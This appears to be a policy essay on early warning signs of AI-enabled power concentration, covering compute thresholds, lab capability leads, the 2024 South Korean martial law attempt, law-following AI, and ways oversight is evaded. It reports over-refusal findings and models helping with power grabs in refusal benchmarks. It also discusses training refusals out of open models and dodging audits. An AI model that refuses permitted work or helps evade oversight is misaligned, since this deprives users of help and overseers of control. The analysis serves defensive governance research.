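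*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains why lawyers like this measure. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Training runs large enough to cross the threshold cost millions of dollars, so the rule doesn't affect universities and small companies. The article treats a threshold only as a filter that picks out models for further scrutiny, such as reporting and testing, because compute doesn't measure danger precisely. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, but the ability appeared quite suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute.

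A compute threshold is a tripwire with a mild response, which is appropriate because many harmless companies will cross it. But dangerous models may no longer do so. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

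These remarks imply that a law covering only models above 10^26 operations would miss some of the best models in the world. Outsiders also couldn't tell that it was missing them, because they overestimated how much compute the models had used. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the figures, notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The threshold might still cover those.

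Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. MIRI's own analysis, which looks at the models that reached each level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025 and counts improvements made after the main training run, estimates 16- to 60-fold. The table shows how far each rate would lower the compute needed to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

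| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed two years later |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 |

After two years, the European threshold would still just cover such a model on the slowest estimate, but would be more than 300 times too high on the fastest. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more developers who are nowhere near the frontier. backslashN, the pseudonymous author who began the discussion, worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips will fail sooner than their designers expected. The same problem applies within one country, where a plotter might train a dangerous system in part of a data centre that nobody thought worth monitoring.

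Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments. A would-be ruler would also need it to run large numbers of AI workers once they exist. A company's total stock of chips may therefore predict how much its AI could do better than a single model's training cost predicts what that model can do.

The state laws now in force mostly gather information. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California chose this approach because acting too early might entrench rules that don't work, while acting too late might leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore requires companies to disclose evidence that later laws can use. Even this modest kind of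 trigger can miss incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI that year.

### Measuring the model instead

If compute is a poor guide to capability, regulators could try to measure capability more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a model's loss, the error it makes in predicting text it has not seen. Companies would adopt common numerical limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would make an if-then commitment not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

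Loss reveals changes that a count of operations misses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 models, in which a measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had argued against compute thresholds by citing growing evidence that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was stalling. That argument is now out of date, because pretraining was not stalling, at least at OpenAI. Caputo's related point still holds, however, because companies can also improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer, which a threshold on training compute doesn't take into account.

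Loss has limits as a tripwire for seizures of power. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Kaplan welcomes the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in response, but warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Loss also doesn't measure whether a model obeys the law or only the chief executive.

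### How a lead of months becomes a large gap

A company with the most capable AI is dangerous mainly if nobody else's AI can check it. Cotra explains that a small lead could grow large enough for this once AI does most of the research. A rival four months behind would still be four months behind, but the leader would make much more progress in those four months than it used to.

Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, gives a rough measure of the gap. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In the table, this is the normal pace, and the other rows show what a four-month lead would be worth at faster paces. The fastest is Davidson's scenario, in which three years of progress happen in four months.

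| Speed of progress | Lead in calendar time | Lead in normal progress | Lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 4 months | 5 |
| Twice normal | 4 months | 8 months | 9 |
| Nine times normal | 4 months | 36 months | 42 |

A tripwire set in calendar months would never move, so it should measure the difference in capability.

Research might not speed up this much. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, which suggests that progress has depended partly on a growing supply of chips and would slow without it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson accepts this point but thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

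Small capability leads currently come and go. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to that week's *Epoch Brief*. By 17 November, Epoch had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. A tripwire set at a five-point lead would have gone off and reset in about a week. It might also have gone off by accident, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for one 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was almost five points wide.

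A sudden leap in capability can also have an innocent explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several for an earlier jump by Anthropic. The company had been behind on Epoch's index and may have just caught up, or it may have spent unusually heavily on one round of training, bringing forward gains it couldn't repeat the next time.

A higher threshold of 20 points would produce fewer false alarms. Twenty points is about 17 months of normal progress, and only a few months separated the top three companies in June 2026. But the higher threshold would also leave less time to respond. If a company started five points ahead and progressed at nine times the normal pace while its rival kept to the normal pace, its lead would reach 20 points in about seven weeks. A regulator that received quarterly reports could miss the whole change, and one that tested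 only released models might never see it.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Cotra notes that the leading company could keep its most advanced AI to itself, without selling it even to the government. The gap that matters most would then be between the company's internal models and everyone else's. Outsiders know little about that gap. OpenAI's chart of its loss includes one internal model, which is a start, but a legislator can't tell from it what the model can do.

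The most complete outside review so far came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

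The main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference does not necessarily mean that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers, because METR offers more mundane explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. A tripwire that depended on the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 would mostly lead to disputes about statistics.

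The public can't settle such arguments because it hasn't seen most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of the underlying evidence, which METR says often had more than one plausible interpretation.

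Anthropic's reporting shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer has reached a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated from that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

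The public read that judgement on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. In Davidson's fast scenario, three years of progress could have happened in the meantime. The tripwire would also have raised a false alarm, because METR's finding concerns the speed of research and does not suggest that anyone at Anthropic was trying to seize power. If other companies speed up too, as seems likely, they will all set off the tripwire.

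A sign like this can justify only a mild response, but is still one of the most useful, because research speeds up before the capability gap opens. Davidson thinks AI's skill at AI research is probably the most important thing to watch. The obvious response is to give outsiders more access, so that the next warning reaches them within days. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. The company also plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

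### Sharing access

Companies and governments could also respond to a wide lead by giving more people access to the leader's AI. Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. Company insiders would then have no better AI adviser or researcher than customers could buy, and outsiders could test the model themselves. She adds that a third party would have to verify compliance.

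A company could comply with such a rule and still keep most of the advantage. It might price the model out of reach or offer very little capacity. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses more than three times as much compute to make AI more capable as it does to serve customers, so it could run far more copies for itself than it sold. A sales rule therefore needs a second rule about capacity. In the slower version of their example, Larsen and Dean raise the customers' share of compute to 51 per cent and cut the share for capabilities research to 19 per cent. Their concern is AI takeover, but the change would also leave the company with less computing power for its own use.

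Some AI capabilities are too dangerous to sell to everyone. Davidson gives the example of AI that can design powerful weapons. He doesn't think the public should see how it is used, but he finds it frightening that a company, or a few people in the executive branch, might use it in secret. He would inform a wider group drawn from existing checks and balances, such as Congress and the courts. That group should include members of the opposition, since a president's allies could see everything and still keep quiet.

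Davidson and colleagues also advise governments not to merge the leading projects into one. A reader commenting on Cotra's proposal thinks that partial or full nationalisation is more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it would bring its own dangers. As a warning sign, a merger has advantages over compute shares and benchmark scores because it is rare, usually needs a dated law or order, and would be hard to hide from thousands of employees. Governments might well have good reasons to merge projects, so the agreed response should be one a well-meaning government could accept, such as dividing authority over the merged project among several officials before it starts work.

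### The dangers of wide access and close races

Spreading capability widely has drawbacks. Cotra warns that keeping several companies level makes it harder to stop AI systems themselves from taking over, because companies in a tight race have no time to spare for safety work. Wide access also helps criminals. Someone who thinks a rogue AI or an engineered disease is a greater danger than a coup could reasonably prefer one careful company with a long lead.

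In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but rejects that conclusion. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. He wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, though he admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. His argument is convincing for flaws that researchers can find and fix, but much weaker for a capability that one malicious user could use to cause a catastrophe before anyone fixed the problem.

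However, a company can sell access to a model while keeping it on its own machines, where the company can watch for misuse and refuse dangerous requests. This spreads the benefits without giving rivals the means to race, and it probably addresses most of the worry about criminals.

The leading companies could also slow down together, which would give them time for safety work and keep a lead of months from growing into a vast one. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate, with little confidence in the details, that a 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the point at which AI research becomes self-reinforcing. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) work on the definitions such a cap would need. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than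 let real capabilities research through, which is sensible when the penalty is a smaller budget for one kind of work. They leave services for outside customers largely unrestricted, partly because outside access spreads power.

A company that sells access to its model can later take that access away or make it worse. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could, without telling them, give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but a company that meant to seize power would not, and its customers might not find out. Courts, legislators and rival safety teams that rely on a leading model to check its maker would need a contract that forbids such changes and a copy of the model running on machines the maker does not control.

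## What happens when soldiers and officials who can refuse orders are replaced by AI?

A court with its own copy of a leading AI model might recognise an unlawful order at once, but somebody still has to refuse to carry it out. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean officers who refused, objected or delayed helped parliament defeat the president's attempt to rule by martial law. AI systems may eventually do many of those officers' jobs.

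### The night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol had been in conflict with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, for two years. At 10.27 p.m. he declared martial law on television and accused his opponents of sympathising with North Korea. A South Korean president can declare martial law, but parliament can vote to end it (Rising and Kim, 2024, *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*). Members of parliament therefore set off for the Assembly as soon as they heard. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey and asked citizens to come to help members get in.

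Police were restricting entry within half an hour, according to The Korea Times' *Timeline* (2024). At 11.25 p.m. the army chief of staff became martial law commander, and a decree soon banned all political activity. At about 11.40 helicopters brought troops to the Assembly, where citizens and parliamentary aides tried to block them. By around midnight more than 150 members had arrived, including the 67-year-old speaker, who had climbed over a fence. At 12.24 a.m. soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building, while aides piled furniture in the corridors.

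Yoon had told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members had gathered to vote. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, a brigade commander later testified that Kwak relayed this order to him between 12.50 and 1.00 a.m. and told him to cut the electricity if necessary. At 1.02 a.m. 190 members voted unanimously to lift martial law. The motion needed a majority of all 300 members, so it would have failed if the troops had kept out 40 of those 190.

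Soldiers began leaving within minutes. Yoon held out until 4.27 a.m., when he announced that he would accept the vote.

### Who refused, and how

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused the helicopters permission to cross it three times, first at 10.46 p.m., because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Won (2025) estimates in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* that his refusals delayed the troops by 40 minutes.

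Military lawyers also made the orders harder to carry out. When the head of the counterintelligence command ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected. One army corps sent no troops after its legal director advised that the order was unlawful. A counterintelligence officer turned back at a motorway rest stop. A member of parliament quoted in The Korea Times (2024) credited the unit's passive resistance with preventing the servers from being taken.

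Kwak's part is harder to judge. He told investigators that the defence minister called him at least ten times that night. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-defense minister pressured troops to enter Assembly during martial law* (2024), he halted his men after field commanders reported that they could not proceed. In Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024), he says he thought the order to drag out lawmakers was clearly illegal. But he had sent the troops, and his subordinate's testimony suggests that he also passed the order on.

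Similar doubts surround Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whom Won praises for telling his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. In August 2026 special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. They denied that he had refused orders, although an earlier special prosecutor had concluded that he responded passively or in effect refused. His lawyers say he thought the operation was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately held the troops back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

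Some people openly defied orders, while others asked for reasons, waited for clarification or did half of what they had been told. These delays helped parliament, whatever people's motives were. The Constitutional Court's ruling that removed Yoon from office, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), attributes parliament's quick vote to public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police".

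Poor planning also helped. The criminal court that sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 found that he had not prepared very carefully and had tried to limit the use of force. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* notes that the same court gave the defence minister 30 years and the national police chief 12. Yoon denies the charge, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to a Korean news report by 한 (2026), *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*.

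### The same night with obedient machines

Suppose that AI systems had held these jobs and had done whatever the president or his minister told them.

| What people did | What obedient machines would probably have done |
|---|---|
| An airspace officer asked three times what the flight was for | Cleared the helicopters at 10.46 p.m. |
| Field commanders stopped short of the chamber | Kept going until they had removed the members |
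| Lawyers objected to seizing the election servers | Seized them |
| Police and intelligence chiefs did not track down the politicians on an arrest list | Started searching for them immediately |
| A soldier backed away from a woman who grabbed his rifle and asked if he was ashamed | Pushed past her |

The airspace officer's delay alone may have been enough to affect the result. Without it, the helicopters would have landed at about 11.00 p.m. The soldiers took 44 minutes from landing to breaking in, so at the same pace they would have been inside by 11.44, before enough members had arrived to vote. Yoon could have gained that time by automating only the airspace officer's job, even with human soldiers in the helicopters.

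If machines that obeyed only the president had replaced the soldiers, members of parliament would still have climbed the fences, citizens would still have come, and the vote would have had the same legal force. But the soldiers left after the vote because they accepted that it bound them, whereas the machines would have stayed until the president ordered them to leave.

Obedient machines might also make attempts to seize power more common. Many would-be plotters presumably give up because they can't be sure their troops will obey, and a president with obedient machines would not have that worry.

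### Signs that outsiders could count

Auditors could start with the share of armed and police units that can act without human operators. They should include units that currently require human approval but could operate without it, because a commander may be able to turn that requirement off with a software setting. A national average could mislead them. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening. An army in which 5 per cent of units are autonomous, all of them stationed around the capital, is more worrying than one with 20 per cent spread along a distant border.

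The number of people who must cooperate before an order takes effect is just as important. The table shows the chance that at least one person in the chain refuses an unlawful order, assuming each independently has some chance of refusing.

| People in the chain | If each has a 10% chance of refusing | If each has a 20% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |

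If each of ten people independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is 89 per cent. Replacing nine of them with obedient software would cut that to 20 per cent, even if the tenth was as willing to refuse as before. Real officers influence one another, and a president who appoints all ten can pick people who won't refuse, so the true figures for long chains are probably lower. Auditors should also check that human approvals involve real judgement, because an officer who has four seconds to approve each of several hundred targets can hardly act as a check.

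A third sign is dependence on one supplier. If one company provides the AI for most of the armed forces, a single bad update or a hidden loyalty that inspectors missed could affect nearly all of them. Three contractors that build on the same underlying model should count as one supplier.

Finally, auditors could look for ways to give orders outside the normal chain of command. Yoon called the national police commissioner six times, and phoned Kwak and the deputy head of the intelligence service directly. Presidents also phone generals for innocent reasons, so calls like these are weak evidence until it is nearly too late. But if a control panel let the president's staff direct armed drones without going through the military command, auditors could find it long before anyone misused it.

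All of these signs have ordinary explanations. Armies automate because recruits are scarce, and they use a single supplier because it is cheaper. The response to a breach should therefore be mild, such as adding a second approver or delaying the next delivery until another company has won part of the contract.

### How far automation has gone

Armies still consist mostly of people, but drones have become essential to warfare, and armed forces already use munitions that circle an area and pick out targets by themselves. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* reports that militaries are also seeking autonomy in planning missions, coordinating forces and deciding when to attack. Police forces have moved more slowly. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman using a robot that carried explosives and was steered by a person.

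Existing rules mostly address other dangers. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, chiefly to prevent them from attacking the wrong target. A fleet of these weapons could meet all of these requirements and still be under one person's control.

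The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For some civilian uses, it has the kind of rule that might help, requiring at least two people to confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. But governments can exempt the police from this check if they consider it disproportionate.

### Dividing command among people and suppliers

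Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose experts think 400 armed drones would be enough to take the capital. If no officer can direct more than 100, at least four officers have to join the plot. The president can remain commander-in-chief, but orders to use the fleet must pass through several people who can refuse them.

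The main drawback of requiring several officials to approve an order is delay. A ship's missile defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time to consult three officials. Legislators could let such systems fire on their own but require several approvals for anything that moves armed machines into the capital or points them at people inside the country. Armed forces also have a reason of their own to divide control, because an enemy can disable or take over a single command point.

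Buying from three suppliers instead of one makes an army safer only if no supplier provides enough machines to seize the capital, and if the other two suppliers' machines could stop an attempt. Suppose each company has a 10 per cent chance of delivering compromised systems. With one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of the army's systems are compromised. With three independent suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to 27 per cent.

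Both measures preserve some human ability to refuse orders, but both become harder to keep as machines get faster and cheaper than people. Another approach is to build machines that can refuse orders.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents serve the people they work for only within the law. At least in high-stakes government work, an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if breaking them would help its user. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Current models can already read statutes and cases and reason about them with some reliability, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, which earlier scholars thought would be necessary.

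The idea extends an old legal principle. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency has always assumed people who act for others keep their own duty to obey the law. An official who follows a criminal order may go to prison, as several of Yoon's subordinates have. The threat of prison does not deter an AI, so it would have a reason to obey the law only if someone built it to do so, or if breaking the law might get the person it acts for into trouble.

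O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who punishes an insolent prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived and the state may be immune.

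O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a government would be wise to avoid such problems by refusing to use AI agents at all, since the agents could improve public services and officials may need them to supervise other AI systems. A state that abstained might also fall behind its rivals. They would rather bar agents from sensitive government jobs until someone has shown that they reliably follow the law. They also suggest that courts could set aside decisions made by agents that do not reliably follow the law, and that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks proof of good behaviour.

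### What the companies ask of their models

Some developers already ask their models to refuse certain requests for help gaining power. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its general-access models. Anthropic compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation earlier tyrants needed, and wants it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping with the most extreme seizures of power is one of a few things Claude should never do, however good the argument for it seems.

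OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, covers similar topics but has less about coups. OpenAI prohibits using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding people's participation in civic life. These rules take priority over customers' instructions. Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave.

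### Tests of whether models refuse

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models from American and Chinese developers on 576 requests for help in shifting power. The user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, to reduce someone else's power, or to take someone else's power for themselves. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained no significant help.

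| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Take power from one person | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models drew roughly the distinctions one would hope for, but they helped more often than not even when a whole society would lose power. Refusal rates across all the requests, including a control group that shifted no power, ranged from about 1 per cent to about 35 per cent depending on the model. A plotter who can choose among suppliers would therefore pick a model that helps.

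These figures do not measure how often models break their developers' rules. The requests named no illegal methods, and a few were fictional or about office politics, so some of the help was probably harmless. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Most importantly, they tested requests for advice. A model that writes a strategy memo for a would-be ruler might still refuse to send armed drones into parliament, or the other way round. Nobody has published a comparable test of orders to armed systems.

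*Blind Refusal* (2026) suggests that models can also be too obedient to rules. Researchers asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, and the models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but still declined to help. After a successful coup, models like these might refuse to help the resistance because the new government had banned it.

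### An order that looks lawful

The most difficult orders are formally valid, but a court would probably strike them down. Suppose a president has declared an emergency, and parliament will vote tomorrow on whether to end it. Tonight the president orders police drones to close the parliament building for 48 hours because of a bomb threat. The law lets the police close any public building in danger, and the right minister has signed the order. The AI system that controls the drones estimates an 80 per cent chance that a court would strike the order down, but no court can rule before the vote.

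Suppose obeying an unlawful order would do 50 units of harm, because it could let the president keep emergency powers, and refusing a lawful one would do 10, because the bomb might be real. Under the threshold rule used earlier for warnings, the system should refuse whenever the chance that the order is unlawful exceeds 10 in 60, or about 17 per cent. It should therefore refuse this order, but it would also refuse many lawful ones.

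The drones could obey more narrowly by clearing and searching the building while members met in another hall. This would protect people from the bomb without stopping the vote. If it did 1 unit of harm whether or not the order was lawful, it would be better than either obeying in full or refusing for any probability between 2 and 90 per cent, so the system would not need a precise legal forecast.

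Designers may not want drones to make such calculations, since someone could manipulate the estimates. Legislators could instead decide in advance that certain orders are always invalid, as Norway did in 1949 for orders to stop mobilising. For example, they could forbid armed systems to stop parliament from meeting, whoever signs the order. This rule would invalidate the bomb-threat order without requiring any judgement about the president's motives.

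The same rule would have worked in Seoul. Yoon had the power to declare martial law, and a cautious system might well have accepted his declaration at 10.27 p.m. But he had no power to stop parliament from voting to end it, so an order to drag out its members was much easier to judge than the declaration. Kwak made a similar distinction when he sent the troops but later halted them.

### Objections to machines that refuse

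Lawyers often disagree about what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having AI agents predict how a court would rule, ignoring improper influences such as bribes. They admit that this gives little guidance on the many rules for presidents and ministers that courts are unlikely ever to consider. After two years, South Korea's judges still disagree about parts of the martial law case. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of the former prime minister's conviction and demanded strict proof of what he intended. That dispute concerns one man's guilt, but all eight Constitutional Court judges agreed that sending troops to obstruct parliament was unlawful. A short list of forbidden orders could therefore avoid much of the uncertainty.

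Concentrating legal judgement in a few AI systems is also risky because copies of one model will usually reach the same conclusion about an order, whereas human officers often disagree. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of recognising an unlawful order, there is a 20 per cent chance that none of its copies refuses. With three independently built models of the same quality, the chance that none refuses is below 1 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly worry that a single judge might be able to change how every law-following system behaves. They suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should be the first to hear disputes that could have this effect.

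The problem is harder when a ruler can change the law. A president who controls parliament and the courts could legalise almost anything, and a system that only followed the law would enforce it. Anthropic's answer is to have its models consider legitimacy and accountability as well as legality. This gives some protection against a captured legislature, but it lets a company's model judge an elected government, which many people would find unacceptable. A more modest solution would be to slow changes to the list of forbidden orders, for example by requiring two votes with an election between them. The government could still pass its law at once, but armed machines would not enforce the disputed part until after the election.

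Military officers will object that a weapon that disputes orders could lose a war. An enemy might feed it false legal claims to make it stand down. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a machine could lawfully reject one. The best reply is to limit refusals to a few domestic cases. Systems would follow ordinary orders abroad but refuse to act against parliament, the courts or election officials at home. They should also refuse passively, because a drone that lands and reports why is much less dangerous than one that attacks its commander. Anthropic asks Claude to object openly and stop helping, without deceiving or sabotaging anyone.

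But a system with false information may fail to recognize that it is in one of these situations, as Colonel Cho did, according to his lawyers. Parliament could reduce this problem with its own secure channel to the machines, which the speaker could use to report that members were meeting or had voted.

Finally, rulers could use versions without any of these rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and anyone with a copy of an open model can train the refusals away. Governments may also ask suppliers for fewer restrictions, and some companies have already quarrelled with the US military over this. A law could require every armed system to run an approved version, and Longview Philanthropy suggests checking this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model with an independent register. A president could still order the army to ignore the register, but the army would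 then have to replace the software on thousands of machines while auditors, suppliers and technicians could see the fingerprints change. Replacing approved software without parliament's consent would therefore make a good tripwire, especially if the machines stopped working until the approved version was restored.

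## How would outsiders learn that oversight is being circumvented?

When a president has the army install unapproved software, an alarm goes off only if someone still compares the machines' software fingerprints with the register of approved software. The president can prevent the alarm by dismissing that person. Tripwires based on compute, capability or command of weapons also depend on inspectors, so a plotter has good reason to stop the inspections first.

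Evading oversight can also be stronger evidence of a plot than most other signs, because many harmless officials command a lot of drones but few tamper with an audit. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 officials are plotting, and that 60 per cent of plotters and 0.5 per cent of the others tamper with records. Auditors who caught all the tampering would find 60 plotters and about 50 harmless officials. An official who tampered would therefore have about a 55 per cent chance of being a plotter, well above the 29 per cent that justified a shutdown in the earlier example.

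That result depends on harmless people following the rules. If 5 per cent of them skipped the logging system because it was slow, the chance would fall to 11 per cent. Rules that are easy to follow make better tripwires, because fewer people have an innocent reason to break them.

Whoever evades oversight usually controls much of the evidence. A chief executive, for example, employs the witnesses, owns the servers that hold the logs and decides which rooms the auditors may enter.

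### In governments, in companies and between them

A government can evade oversight by dismissing inspectors, ignoring court orders or not telling the legislature how it uses AI. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In September 2025 a federal judge found that he had broken this law, but declined to reinstate them. In 1981, before the law required advance notice, President Reagan had also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited. These dismissals were public, but outsiders cannot see what the inspectors would have found had they stayed.

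Legislators may never learn of some uses of AI. Davidson and colleagues warn that even a government AI project may not inform the legislature by default, and advise legislators to demand information rather than wait for it. A bipartisan Senate bill would go some way towards this by directing the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

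Company executives might circumvent oversight by waiving safety rules for a few people, using the strongest models without leaving a record, or keeping the board uninformed. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The release was not a bid for power, but a board that learns about a product from social media is unlikely to find out that the chief executive is privately using an unreleased model.

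Governments and companies can also make secret agreements, or one can pressure the other. For example, in 2008 the US government threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day unless it handed over users' communications. The pressure was lawful, since Yahoo had challenged the demand before a secret court and lost, but the public did not learn of the threatened fines until 2014. A six-year delay would be far too long if a government secretly pressed an AI company to change whom its models obey.

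### Employees who notice first

Employees are often the first to know. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

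The number of witnesses matters as much as their protection. If 30 people know about a plot and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 79 per cent chance that somebody will. If AI systems replace 27 of them, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Even if better legal protection tripled each remaining person's chance of reporting the plot, the overall chance would rise only to 39 per cent.

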